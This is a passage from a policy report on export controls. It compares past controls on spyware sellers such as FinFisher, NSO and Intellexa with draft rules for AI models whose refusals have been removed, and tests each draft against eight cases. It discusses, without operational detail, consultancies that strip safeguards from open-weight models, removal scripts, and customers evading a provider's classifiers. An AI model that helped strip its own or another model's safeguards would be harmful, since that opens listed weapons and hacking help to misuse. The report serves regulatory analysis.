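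Several of the best-known examples of this work cross borders, though the overall share is hard to estimate. The British institute tests American models before and after release, and O'Brien and colleagues' experiments on filtered training data were a joint project of the institute and the American research group EleutherAI.

Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that existing controls already hinder biosecurity testing of AI models. Developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon by asking specialists to try to get such help from it. If the model explains how to produce ricin or modify a dangerous virus, its answer may be controlled technology. Sharing that answer with a Canadian specialist in San Francisco may then be a deemed export, as may sharing the test questions or the report. A licence can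 take a month or more, while developers usually want to finish testing within weeks.

How serious this is depends on which regulations apply. Exporters need no licence to share technology for many of the biological items the Commerce Department controls, provided the recipients are nationals of the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons. A team of Americans, Canadians and Europeans may therefore not need a licence. The State Department's arms regulations are much stricter. They cover agents designed or modified for military use, and their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude biological agents. A developer can get permission for several years at a time but must name the foreign specialists in advance.

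Another rule bars Americans from doing anything they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons anywhere. Bloomfield and colleagues don't think it should apply to someone who tests a model in good faith, but BIS has not confirmed this, and the threat of prison might make a researcher hesitate.

Most of this harm is predicted, as it was in the comments of 2015. Bloomfield and colleagues describe no specific test that a developer delayed or abandoned. Their best evidence is an October 2025 submission to the White House in which OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. OpenAI has an interest in lighter regulation, but it is unlikely to have invented this complaint, since a company that only wanted to save money could test less.

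Bloomfield and colleagues also see a benefit in the controls. A developer whose public model gives controlled information to foreigners may be breaking the law, so it has a reason to test the model carefully before releasing it. Bloomfield and colleagues would keep that incentive and make the testing easier.

The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Read literally, it required a licence before a British engineer at Anthropic could work on Fable while the company was trying to repair the model's safeguards. Anthropic finished the repair anyway, though the restriction may have slowed it. The 2021 cybersecurity rule would have let the same engineer handle a controlled hacking tool without any paperwork.

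### What would carry over to AI

Supporters of a control on customization can reply that the drafters of 2013 had no precedent to work from, while drafters today could include the exemptions from the start. This is a good reply to the claim that any such control must cripple research. Including them early also matters because fixing the intrusion software text took four years at Wassenaar and another four in Washington, and a restricted AI model can become ordinary within a few months. But the existing exemptions fit some kinds of AI work much better than others.

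The exemption for vulnerability disclosure would transfer easily to hosted models. Anthropic was responsible for the weakness that Amazon reported in Fable, and could fix it for every user at once. An AI version of the exemption would cover the report, its attached examples and the joint work on a fix. It would also be difficult to abuse. The Californian consultancy couldn't describe its work as disclosure, because its foreign client wants to use a model without refusals and isn't responsible for fixing one.

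The exemption fits open-weight models badly because a developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded. If a researcher tells Moonshot how to strip the refusals from Kimi K3, Moonshot can only use the information for its next model, though hosting companies can add their own filters. A drafter would have to extend the exemption to reports that improve later models or help others limit the damage.

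Much safety research doesn't involve a particular flaw that could be reported. Hossain and colleagues were comparing defences in general, and the British and American institutes were measuring ability. BIS's narrow reading of disclosure would cover neither. Academics could often rely on the separate exclusion for research they intend to publish, but a company's confidential test results generally wouldn't qualify.

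This work would need its own exemption. Bloomfield and colleagues propose one for biosecurity testing that would let approved organizations work with specialists from low-risk countries if the organizations screened their staff, kept records and accepted audits. The same conditions could apply to testing models without safeguards. They would suit a large developer or a government institute, but an independent researcher or a student like Wilcox would find them much harder to meet than the terms of the cybersecurity exception, which requires no approval.

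The generous treatment of deemed exports to foreign staff could carry over almost unchanged, and would avoid the strangest effect of the June order. The exclusion of foreign governments needs more thought. The cybersecurity exception would cover the British institute, because Britain isn't on the list of excluded governments, but not a state laboratory in China or Israel. A joint American and Chinese test of a dangerous model would therefore need a licence, even if both governments wanted the test.

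The consent condition would not work for downloaded models, because people who alter a model on their own computer need nobody else's permission. Drafters could instead base the rule on whether the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the model to attack others or to make a weapon. The supplier would then have to judge the customer's plans, which is harder than checking that a bank has authorised a test of its own network.

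The cybersecurity rule also mostly doesn't cover services, which makes hosted models difficult to control. BIS told penetration testers that running their software for a foreign client from a server in the United States is not an export, and that the EAR control goods, software and technology but not services. If a rule on safeguard removal worked the same way, a British researcher could use an American hosted model with its filters off without anyone needing a licence, and so could the Toronto company that trains away a model's refusals. To stop the company, a government would have to extend the rule to hosted access, and it would then need a new exemption for the researcher.

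## How controls on spyware were enforced

The American licence exception is too recent to judge, but the Wassenaar entries on intrusion software took effect across the EU on 31 December 2014, according to Lichtenbaum and colleagues, long enough ago to ask whether they stopped the sales that prompted them. Most of the public evidence concerns four companies. No export office is known to have put any of these companies out of business by refusing a licence, and losing access to money seems to have hurt them more.

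### Hacking Team's general licence

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold police forces and intelligence agencies a program similar in function to FinSpy. In July 2015, an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of the company's emails, contracts and source code. The files showed sales to the governments of Sudan, Ethiopia, Egypt and other countries, and how the company dealt with Italian officials.

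In autumn 2014, before the new entries applied in Italy, the economic development ministry told Hacking Team that it needed a licence for its exports because of the risk to human rights. This end-use control took effect immediately. Executives wrote that it could ruin the business and asked for help from Italian agencies that used the company's software. The ministry gave way within weeks, and in 2015 it granted the company a general licence, which allowed sales to approved countries without separate applications.

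The ministry withdrew that licence on 31 March 2016, and Hacking Team then needed permission for each sale outside the EU. Egypt had been a customer, and the Italian student Giulio Regeni had been found murdered in Cairo eight weeks earlier. Commentators linked the withdrawal to the murder, but nobody has established that the murder was the reason for it.

The effect of the withdrawal is hard to judge because the leak had already driven away customers and made the company's source code public. Another Italian firm bought Hacking Team in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs. In October 2025, the Russian security company Kaspersky traced attacks on organizations in Russia and Belarus to Memento's spyware. Memento's chief executive confirmed that the spyware was the company's and blamed a government customer. It is not publicly known whether Italy licensed that sale.

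### FinFisher and the sale to Turkey

The German case against FinFisher best shows how a seller responded to the new rule. WorldECR's *Four indicted in Germany for violating export controls on surveillance software* (2023) quotes Munich prosecutors as saying that the licence requirement posed "an existential threat" to the group. FinFisher's managers therefore took the rule seriously, but the prosecutors said they decided to evade it by hiding sales.

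The prosecutors describe a contract worth €5.04 million, signed at the end of January 2015, within weeks of the rule taking effect. It covered software, hardware, support and training for the Turkish intelligence service, MIT. The contract named a Bulgarian company as the seller and a "General Directorate for Customs Control" in Ankara as the buyer, but no such directorate existed. The managers in Munich ran the whole deal.

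Routing the contract through Bulgaria made the sale harder for German officials to notice, but it did not make the sale legal, because Bulgaria applied the same EU rule as Germany. Germany had issued no export licences for surveillance software since 2015, according to ECCHR's *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations* (2023), a statement from a human rights group in Berlin. Yet current versions of FinSpy kept turning up in Egypt, Myanmar and Turkey, so the licensing figures alone would have made the German control look more effective than it was.

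Private groups found the evidence. In summer 2017, FinSpy appeared on a website that imitated a Turkish opposition campaign. Technical analysis showed that this version was created after the licence requirement took effect, and *Illegal Spyware Exports*, by the German civil liberties group GFF, puts the probable export between October 2016 and June 2017. GFF, ECCHR and two other organizations filed a criminal complaint in July 2019.

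Police searched the company's premises in October 2020. Duane Morris' *Germany* (2023) notes that the inquiry needed cooperation from Sweden, Cyprus, Malaysia, Bulgaria and Romania. Prosecutors seized the group's accounts, and FinFisher filed for insolvency in March 2022. Prosecutors charged four managers in May 2023, more than eight years after the Turkish contract. No trial or verdict is publicly known as of late 2026, so the account of the Bulgarian arrangement remains an allegation.

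ECCHR attributes the closure to the seizure, and the timing supports this. The licence requirement contributed indirectly, because without it prosecutors would have had no export offence to investigate.

### NSO Group, a licensed exporter

Israel's defence ministry licensed the exports of NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus. In 2021, an international group of journalists reported that NSO's customers had used Pegasus against journalists, activists and politicians, including dozens in Europe. The export control had operated as designed, in the sense that NSO had sought and received its government's permission to export.

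The United States could not revoke an Israeli licence. On 3 November 2021, BIS instead put NSO on the Entity List, a blacklist of organizations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. Officials would refuse licence applications by default. BIS said that NSO had supplied spyware to governments that used it to target officials, journalists, activists and others. The listing restricted what Americans could sell to NSO, but it did not stop NSO from selling Pegasus or Americans from investing in the company.

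NSO had about $500 million of debt at the time. Within weeks, the credit rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default, citing the listing among other problems. Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell spyware from 102 to 37. In 2022, the American defence contractor L3Harris dropped talks about buying NSO's technology after the White House objected. NSO dismissed about 100 employees and replaced its chief executive, Shalev Hulio, the same year.

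But NSO stayed in business, and its customers continued to use Pegasus. *Researchers say EU lawmaker who investigated surveillance was hacked by Israeli spyware* (Satter, 2026) reports that Pegasus was used to hack the phone of Stelios Kouloglou, a member of the European Parliament committee that was investigating spyware, at least three times between October 2022 and March 2023. The hacks show that the system still worked, which takes regular maintenance. They do not prove that NSO made a new sale after the blacklisting, since the customer may have bought the system earlier.

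American investors bought control of NSO in October 2025, reportedly for tens of millions of dollars. A 2019 buyout had valued it at around $1 billion. NSO was still blacklisted in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026).

#### WhatsApp's lawsuit

WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, sued NSO in California in October 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 of its users. Court filings show that NSO developed another way of installing Pegasus through WhatsApp and kept offering it to customers after WhatsApp sued, until technical changes blocked it some time after May 2020.

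The court found NSO liable in December 2024, and in May 2025 a jury awarded $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million to punish the company. Judge Phyllis Hamilton thought the second figure excessive. She reduced it to nine times the first:

9 × $444,719 = $4,002,471

The total is therefore about $4.4 million. NSO had acknowledged spending tens of millions of dollars a year on ways to install its spyware, so it could treat an award of that size as a business expense. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) also describes a permanent injunction, which was potentially much more serious because it barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users.

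In June 2026, Meta asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for breaking the injunction. A Meta investigator had found 23 new accounts whose registration patterns, devices and connections resembled those in earlier NSO testing. Meta withheld the details because spyware companies could use them to avoid detection. Hamilton refused the request on 16 October, writing that Meta had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

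The ruling means only that Meta did not prove NSO violated the injunction. Apple, facing the same difficulty, dropped its own suit against NSO in September 2024 because continuing might have exposed security information.

### Intellexa, from blacklist to verdict

Intellexa sold Predator, a rival to Pegasus. The Atlantic Council's *Markets matter* (2024) calls Intellexa "a complex web of holding companies and vendors", which makes it difficult to say where the business was at any time. Cytrox, the part that developed Predator, had companies in North Macedonia and Hungary. Other parts of Intellexa were in Greece and Ireland.

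The founder, Tal Dilian, had previously worked from Cyprus. In 2019 he showed a Forbes reporter a van full of surveillance equipment. Cypriot police then seized the van and opened an investigation, and he moved the centre of his business to Greece. The timing suggests that he left because of the investigation, though it concerned domestic surveillance, not exports. In late 2021, soon after a stricter EU export regulation took effect, Greece licensed the sale of Predator to Madagascar.

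In July 2023, BIS put two Intellexa and two Cytrox companies on the Entity List. In March 2024, the US Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Dilian, his business partner Sara Hamou and five companies, and it added more people and another company that September. The sanctions froze any property the targets had under American control and forbade Americans to deal with them. Foreign banks usually avoid sanctioned customers too. The Treasury acted under executive orders on malicious cyber activity, so it did not have to show that anyone had broken an export rule.

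After the first sanctions, researchers saw part of Predator's server network disappear and new servers replace it. Exposure by researchers at about the same time may have caused part of the initial drop. In June 2025, the security company Recorded Future reported that Predator was still in use and apparently had a new customer in Mozambique. In December, Google reported that Intellexa was still exploiting newly discovered flaws.

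On 30 December 2025, the Treasury lifted the sanctions on Hamou, Andrea Gambazzi and Merom Harpaz, but kept them on Dilian. According to Satter, the Treasury said the three had "demonstrated measures to separate themselves" from Intellexa, but it published no details. If they did separate themselves, sanctions changed what some individuals did.

Eight weeks later, on 26 February 2026, an Athens court convicted Dilian, Hamou and two others over the use of Predator against people in Greece. ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026) lists ministers, military officers and journalists among the targets. Each defendant received 126 years and eight months but can serve at most eight years because the offences were misdemeanours. The court suspended the sentences pending appeal and asked prosecutors to look into more serious offences, including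 espionage, as Maltezou and Souliotis reported for Reuters.

The delisting and the verdict are consistent, since Hamou could have left Intellexa after the events for which the court convicted her. But together they make it hard for other spyware executives to know what to expect.

EDRi's *Predatorgate* lists the offences as interfering with personal data, breaching the secrecy of communications and gaining unlawful access to information systems. Exporting without a licence is not among them, so the Greek verdict, though the strongest criminal result in any of these cases, is little evidence of whether export controls work. Dilian said in March that he would appeal and would "not be a scapegoat", according to Reuters' *Israeli spyware maker to appeal conviction in Greece's Predator case* (2026). The sentences were still suspended in November.

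### The EU's 2021 regulation

The EU rewrote its export rules partly because of these companies. Regulation 2021/821, in force since September 2021, defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. This definition is based on what a product is for, unlike the 2013 definition of intrusion software, which is based on the protections a program gets past.

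The EU's control list already covered many such products. The new part, Article 5, deals with those that it does not cover:

1. If a government tells an exporter that an unlisted cyber-surveillance item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, the exporter needs a licence.
2. If the exporter's own checks reveal such a purpose, it has to tell the government, which decides whether to require a licence.
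3. A member state may also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion.
4. A government that imposes a requirement normally informs the others. If all of them agree that the same kind of transaction needs a licence, the European Commission publishes a notice to exporters.

The clause can cover a new product before the list is updated. But it depends on what officials and exporters know, and a company that asks its customer few questions will learn little. Each national government still decides on its own exporters' applications, so Germany could not have used the regulation to stop a sale that Greece had approved.

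The published licensing figures are limited. Journalists who surveyed EU governments reported in 2017 that the governments had approved at least 317 applications to export surveillance technology and refused 14, a refusal rate of about 4%. Some governments gave no figures, and the totals mixed spyware with more ordinary equipment, so the rate for spyware alone could be quite different. A low rate could mean that officials approved almost everything, or that companies applied only for sales they expected to be approved. FinFisher's Turkish contract would not have been counted as either an approval or a refusal.

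Under the 2021 regulation, the Commission must report each year on the applications, the items and destinations involved, and the decisions, but it doesn't have to name the sellers or buyers. Outsiders can therefore count refusals but usually can't check whether a particular government misused what it bought.

An AI model could fall under the definition if a company tuned it specifically to search intercepted messages for dissidents. A general-purpose model with its refusals removed probably could not, even if secret police used it for the same job, because nobody specially designed it for surveillance.

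### What each tool achieved

| Tool | Example | What happened afterwards | Evidence that the tool was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| List-based licensing | FinFisher, from 2015 | Managers allegedly hid sales behind a Bulgarian company | Strong, but untested at trial |
| End-use control on one company | Hacking Team, 2014 | Executives lobbied, and the ministry gave way | Strong, from the company's own emails |
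| Withdrawal of a general licence | Hacking Team, 2016 | The company shrank and changed hands | Weak, because the leak came first |
| Blacklisting | NSO, 2021 | Credit and value fell, but Pegasus stayed in use | Fairly strong for the money |
| Financial sanctions | Intellexa, 2024 | Some managers reportedly left, and Predator came back | Mixed |
| Criminal investigation | FinFisher, 2019–2022 | The company closed after prosecutors seized its accounts | Strong |
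| Private lawsuit | WhatsApp against NSO | An injunction and $4.4 million in damages | Weak for any change in conduct |

Blacklisting and seizing accounts had more effect than licensing because they did not depend on the company applying for anything. A licence requirement only stops a seller that applies for a licence or gets caught without one. Lenders and banks have their own reasons to react to a blacklisting, and can do so on the day it appears.

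Prosecution and blacklisting can harm a company before anyone has proved wrongdoing. Prosecutors closed FinFisher before any court had decided whether its managers were guilty. BIS can blacklist a company without a trial, and a wrongly listed company may lose its financing long before it can get the decision changed. Licensing is slower and easier to evade, but it gives an honest exporter a decision before the sale.

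Lawsuits revealed facts that the other tools did not. Court filings in WhatsApp's case described NSO's methods, including its behaviour after the suit began. Victims have also started to sue spyware customers. In July 2026, the UK Supreme Court ruled that Bahrain could not use state immunity to block a claim by two dissidents who say it hacked their laptops with FinSpy (*UK Supreme Court rejects Bahrain immunity claim in spyware case*, The Jerusalem Post). *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States* (Pundyk, 2026) explains that the claim concerns harm from surveillance on British soil. The dissidents still have to prove their case, but the ruling means a buyer might have to pay for misusing a product that its seller exported legally.

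The evidence on relocation is mostly circumstantial. Dilian left Cyprus after a police investigation, and the exploit seller VUPEN left France around the time the new entries were being introduced. Israeli reporters have also described spyware developers setting up in Barcelona after Israel shortened its list of permitted customers. Taxes, recruitment and the weather may also have mattered. FinFisher's alleged move is better documented, but it involved only paperwork.

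### Why so many sales went ahead

Some of the most damaging sales had official approval. Israel approved Pegasus exports to friendly governments, and Greece approved spyware exports to Madagascar. *An Umbrella in a Hurricane* (Pyetranker, 2015) had predicted this kind of trouble, pointing out that the Wassenaar Arrangement has no rule against undercutting, so one member may approve a sale that another has refused. Governments legitimately disagree about which customers can be trusted, but this means a seller needs approval only from the most permissive country where it can set up a company.

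Governments also buy spyware. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that Poland's anti-corruption bureau requested surveillance of Krzysztof Brejza while he was running the opposition's election campaign. The Italian parliament's intelligence committee found the surveillance of several migrant-rights activists lawful, which the activists dispute. In 2024, the United States' immigration enforcement agency signed a $2 million contract with the Israeli spyware company Paragon. The Biden administration suspended the contract for review, and the Trump administration revived it in August 2025.

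A government that uses spyware has reasons to protect its supplier, as Hacking Team found when it asked its Italian customers for help. The government may also want to hide evidence of its own conduct. In June 2023, the European Parliament called for stronger safeguards, a fund for victims' legal costs and an independent laboratory to examine phones. Three years later, members of the committee told Rijtano that neither the Commission nor the member states had acted on these proposals.

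Having subsidiaries spread across several countries slowed enforcement even where a government wanted to act. The Munich prosecutors needed help from five countries to investigate one group, and by the time they brought charges, the company no longer existed. Intellexa's structure was even more complicated, and the Treasury had to keep adding names to its sanctions list.

Secrecy protected both sellers and buyers. Spain and Hungary have cited national security in refusing to tell victims who spied on them or why. Amnesty International's *Convictions in 'Predatorgate' scandal offer rare accountability in abuse of surveillance technology* (2026) records that Greece's Supreme Court cleared the intelligence services and political officials in July 2024, so the four executives are the only people who have been convicted. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Israeli officials had taken documents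 from NSO's offices to keep them out of WhatsApp's lawsuit.

Meta's failed contempt motion shows a subtler version of the problem, in which the victim holds the secret evidence. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity" for the industry. But a judge can't punish a company on the word of its opponent's employee, and courts can restrict sensitive evidence to lawyers and experts. Meta decided that even this limited disclosure was too risky.

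### The case that the controls helped

The measures look more successful if the aim was to make spyware expensive and risky to sell rather than to end the trade. FinFisher no longer operates, and NSO lost most of its value, although NSO's debts and bad publicity would have hurt it anyway. QuaDream, a smaller Israeli company, reportedly closed in 2023, soon after researchers exposed its spyware and while Israel's shorter list of approved export destinations was limiting its market. Banks and engineers now have good reason to hesitate before working with spyware companies.

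Higher costs can protect people even if determined governments still buy spyware. A police force that pays more for each target may watch fewer people, and a poor government may not buy at all. This effect is plausible, but there is no public data on how many people spyware customers targeted before and after the blacklisting. Sales that a control prevented also leave no victims for researchers to find, so the public record probably understates how well the controls worked.

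However, staff keep their knowledge when a company closes. After leaving NSO, Hulio said he was done with spyware, and *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware* (Gee, 2024) found him running new security and AI ventures with former NSO colleagues. These ventures may well be harmless, but someone who wanted to rebuild the old business under another name would be just as free to start again.

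### Which obstacles altered AI models would share

Approving sales to allies would be just as much of a problem with AI. If the interior ministry that wants a model to avoid mentioning a banned party belonged to a close military partner, officials in the exporting country could easily approve the sale for the same reasons that Israel approved sales of Pegasus. Those officials might also want models with fewer refusals for their own agencies, as the US government has wanted, and would be reluctant to punish the company that supplies them.

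Companies that alter open-weight models could relocate more easily than spyware companies. The Californian consultancy could open an office in a country without controls, download the same Chinese model there and serve the same client. It would need only a few engineers and rented computing power, whereas NSO needed a steady supply of undisclosed flaws in phones, which are rare and expensive. But the provider of a leading closed model can't move its data centres, investors and staff abroad to avoid a licence requirement on one product.

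The financial tools would be weaker for similar reasons. Blacklisting hurt NSO because the company had large debts and hundreds of employees. A consultancy with six people and no loans would have much less to lose, and could dissolve and start again.

Spyware also needs maintenance, because Apple and Google keep repairing the flaws it uses and customers depend on the seller for new ones. If sanctions cut off the seller, the spyware gradually stops working. A downloaded model with its refusals removed keeps working for as long as the customer has a computer to run it, although newer models will overtake it. Punishing the supplier after delivery would therefore not affect the copy already sold. Only the provider of a hosted model can still cut the customer off, as Anthropic did in June.

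Detection would also differ. Spyware leaves traces on the victim's phone, and most of the cases above began when somebody examined one. A hospital whose network goes down may find the attacker's code but nothing to show which model wrote it, let alone who altered that model. The provider of a hosted model has better evidence, because it can keep records of what its customers asked. But it might still face the choice Meta faced in court if proving that a customer had evaded its classifiers meant explaining how it noticed.

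Spyware investigators could look for a seller, because FinFisher, NSO and Intellexa charged millions for products their customers couldn't get for free. But many people who strip the safeguards from open-weight models post the results online for free, so there may be no contract, payment or company for a prosecutor, bank or plaintiff to pursue.

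## Four ways to write the control, tested on the same cases

Export rules can do little about volunteers who post altered models online for free, but they can reach consultancies and hosted providers more easily. To regulate those businesses, a government could target the tools for removing safeguards, the finished model, the customer, or the provider's own procedures. No government is known to have published a text for any of these options, so the drafts below are illustrations, based partly on rules that exist or that officials have proposed.

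The drafts all use "listed help" to mean help with writing working exploits or making chemical or biological weapons. They also leave existing American law in place, including its exclusion for published material.

### A list entry for removal tools

> *Illustration:* An exporter needs a licence to send abroad, or release to a foreign person, software specially designed to remove an AI model's refusals to give listed help, whether or not it also removes other refusals. The exporter also needs a licence to send or release the technology required to remove the refusals to give listed help.

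This entry copies the structure of the 2013 controls on intrusion software. The words "alone or with other refusals" matter because many removal methods strip out every refusal at once. Without those words, a seller could argue that its script was not designed specifically for exploits.

*Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models*, by the Stockholm arms-trade institute SIPRI, helps show what such an entry would cover. Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely count as "required" for a controlled item. Training data is a better candidate, because people select and label it to suit the finished model's purpose. An ordinary fine-tuning program would therefore fall outside the tools entry, but the entry would probably cover a private file of 500 questions about nerve agents with answers that give the requested information.

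### A list entry for models without safeguards

For example, the control could require an exporter to get a licence before supplying a foreign person with an AI model, as weights or over a network, if the model (a) scores higher than every open-weight model on the government's test of listed help, with all safeguards off, and (b) comes without safeguards that pass the government's safeguard test.

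Part (a) adapts the rising baseline in the Diffusion Rule, but compares models on the dangerous skill instead of on general benchmarks. In July 2026, the leading American closed models would have been far above the baseline for hacking. Once an open-weight model caught up, the licence requirement would lapse without anyone repealing it.

Part (b) would turn the Commerce Department's reasoning about Fable 5 into a rule, if the department published the standard it never gave Anthropic. Including the words "over a network" would probably require an act of Congress, because BIS's advisory opinions don't treat hosted use as an export. BIS would also have to write the entry from scratch, because it formally deleted 4E091, the old entry for weights, in November 2026.

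### An end-use rule on fine-tuning and expert help

> *Illustration:* An American needs a licence to fine-tune an AI model for a foreign customer, reduce its safeguards or give expert help with either, if they know that the work may assist (a) a foreign military, security or intelligence service that the government has named, (b) an attack on computers without their owners' permission, or (c) the making of chemical or biological weapons.

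A rule much like this already covers other kinds of work. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* forbids Americans to support certain foreign activities without a licence. Support includes "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" them. The activities include work on nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons, and anything done for the military intelligence services of certain countries, among them China and Russia. By default, officials refuse licences to support those services.

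The rule applies even if the American exports nothing, so nobody has to decide whether an engineer's advice counts as technology or whether model weights count as software.

The rule does not cover police or interior ministries. In December 2022 Congress let BIS extend it to Americans' work for "specific foreign military, security, or intelligence services", and in July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed to do so. The proposal defined a foreign-security end user as any body with authority "to arrest, detain, monitor, search, or use force" in its official duties, and included private contractors that do such work. A companion proposal, *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), would have added foreign militaries, arms production and intelligence agencies generally. The regulation in force in August 2026 contained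 none of these additions.

BIS had earlier asked the public how to keep American products from being used in human rights abuses. Of the 22 comments it received, 11 favoured rules about uses and users over lists of products. Exporters argued that the products were too common to list and that lists soon go out of date. They had an interest in a rule that didn't restrict most of their sales, but their point about lists going out of date is a good one for AI.

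#### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

BIS took a similar approach to Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule, which took effect on 19 November. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

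"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This is far too high to stop anyone from removing safeguards, which can take only a few hours of one such chip's arithmetic.

The rule's drafting is more useful than its threshold. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS narrowed its old position on cloud services. The licence requirement applies to the chips, so BIS did not have to call remote use an export. The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips to serve local banks and then takes on a large Chinese customer, the new use needs a licence. The requirement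 depends on where a company has its headquarters, which a supplier can usually find in corporate records, whereas in June Anthropic would have had to find out each user's nationality.

But the method works only when chips cross a border or change hands abroad. An American provider that runs fine-tuning jobs on its own servers in Virginia exports no chips, so BIS would have nothing to attach the condition to.

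### A duty on providers

> *Illustration:* A company needs a licence to fine-tune a model for a foreign customer, or to give a foreign customer a version with reduced safeguards, unless it has verified the customer's identity, screened any training examples, tested the resulting model for listed help and kept records. If the model gives listed help, the company must also have vetted the customer's reason for needing it.

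Like the cybersecurity licence exception, this draft lets a company that meets the conditions go ahead without asking. American officials have proposed or imposed similar checks on computing. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of foreign customers. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, the companies would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking. A chip rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allows some sales to China if, among other conditions, the recipient carries out "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

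Trusted-access programmes such as Anthropic's for Mythos already do much of what the draft would require. The draft would make such vetting a legal condition, which matters most for a provider that would otherwise sell to anyone.

### Eight cases

1. A hospital in Nairobi fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own computers, with advice from an American engineer. Its toxicologists want the model to stop refusing questions about lethal doses.
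2. An academic in Ohio publishes a study of how refusals work inside a model, with code that switches them off.
3. The security team of a Polish electricity company passes an American provider's vetting and gets a hosted model with fewer cyber refusals.
4. The Californian consultancy strips the refusals from open-weight models for any foreign client who pays.
5. An American provider fine-tunes a hosted model for an interior ministry, which will use it to pick out protest organisers from intercepted messages.
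6. A British engineer at an American AI company in San Francisco trains models to resist misuse, and needs versions without refusals to practise on.
7. An American provider tunes a hosted model for the ministry of religious affairs, which wants answers based on its country's inheritance law and no recommendations of wine.
8. Somebody abroad downloads an open-weight model after a volunteer has removed its refusals.

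| Case | Tools entry | Model entry | End-use rule | Provider duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Licence if the engineer sends a private removal script | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Academic | No licence | No licence | No licence, if the rule exempts published work | No licence |
| Vetted defender | No licence | Licence | No licence | No licence after checks |
| Consultancy | Licence for private tools or know-how, but not for a finished model | No licence | Licence if it knows of a named user or purpose | Licence if it runs the training, but not if it only advises |
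| Ministry tracking dissidents | No licence | No licence | Licence if the government has named the ministry | No licence after checks |
| Foreign employee | Licence for unpublished removal methods | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| National norms | No licence | No licence, unless tuning breaks the safeguards | No licence | No licence after checks |
| Altered download | No licence | No licence | No licence | No licence |

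### The defender and the engineer

The model entry covers the Polish defender and the British engineer, the two people on the list officials would least want to delay. It misses the consultancy, whose altered models are no better at hacking than the open-weight models they came from.

Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind in hacking, so a defender who waits a month for a licence could lose a quarter of the time in which they have the better tool. In a similar delay in June, Anthropic's international partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 four days after Commerce had approved it for a set of American organizations.

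A government could answer that this is what a licence is for. The Polish company might have poor security, or an employee who sells access. Officials may also know things about the company that the provider doesn't. These are fair reasons to review each organization's first application, but weak reasons to review every later model. The drafters could write the control so that one approval covers an organization for several years.

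An exemption for employees would solve most of the problem in the engineer's case, and technology control plans could serve as its safeguard. Universities and arms manufacturers already use these plans when foreign staff work near controlled information, and Just Security recommends that AI companies adopt them. A company with such a plan screens the people involved, logs what they do with its internal models, trains them in the rules and audits the results. A leading developer probably does much of this anyway to protect its secrets, but a start-up with four employees may not.

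### How the consultancy could avoid each rule

The tools entry covers the consultancy if it emails a private removal script or explains an unpublished method. It could instead do the training in California and send the client the finished weights, which the entry doesn't cover. It could also give advice based only on published papers, which fall under the published exclusion. Its clients would lose little by this, because public methods work well.

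The provider duty has the opposite weakness, because it covers a firm that runs the training but not one that only advises while the client runs it. A government could combine the two drafts, but the consultancy could still avoid both by giving published advice to a client who does the work.

The end-use rule covers any form of help, so the consultancy can't escape it by changing how it delivers its services. But the rule depends on what the firm knows. The EAR count deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, so a firm that never asks about its clients' plans may be treated as knowing them. If a client writes that it wants attack code for use against a rival's network, the firm's knowledge is easy to show. If the client says it tests banks' security, the consultancy may believe it, and prosecutors would have to show that the firm had reason not to.

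The power Congress granted in 2022 concerns foreign military, security and intelligence services, so it also might not support part (b) of the draft, on unauthorised attacks, when the client is a private company with no connection to them. BIS would then need a new law to cover the customer the consultancy has in mind.

None of the drafts would stop someone else from doing the same work in another country, either. The end-use rule would still bind American citizens who moved there, because it applies to them wherever they are, but it would not bind a foreign competitor's staff.

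### The ministry that tracks dissidents

Three of the drafts allow this sale because it involves no listed help. The ministry wants a model that is good at reading messages and recognising names, and may not need to remove any refusals.

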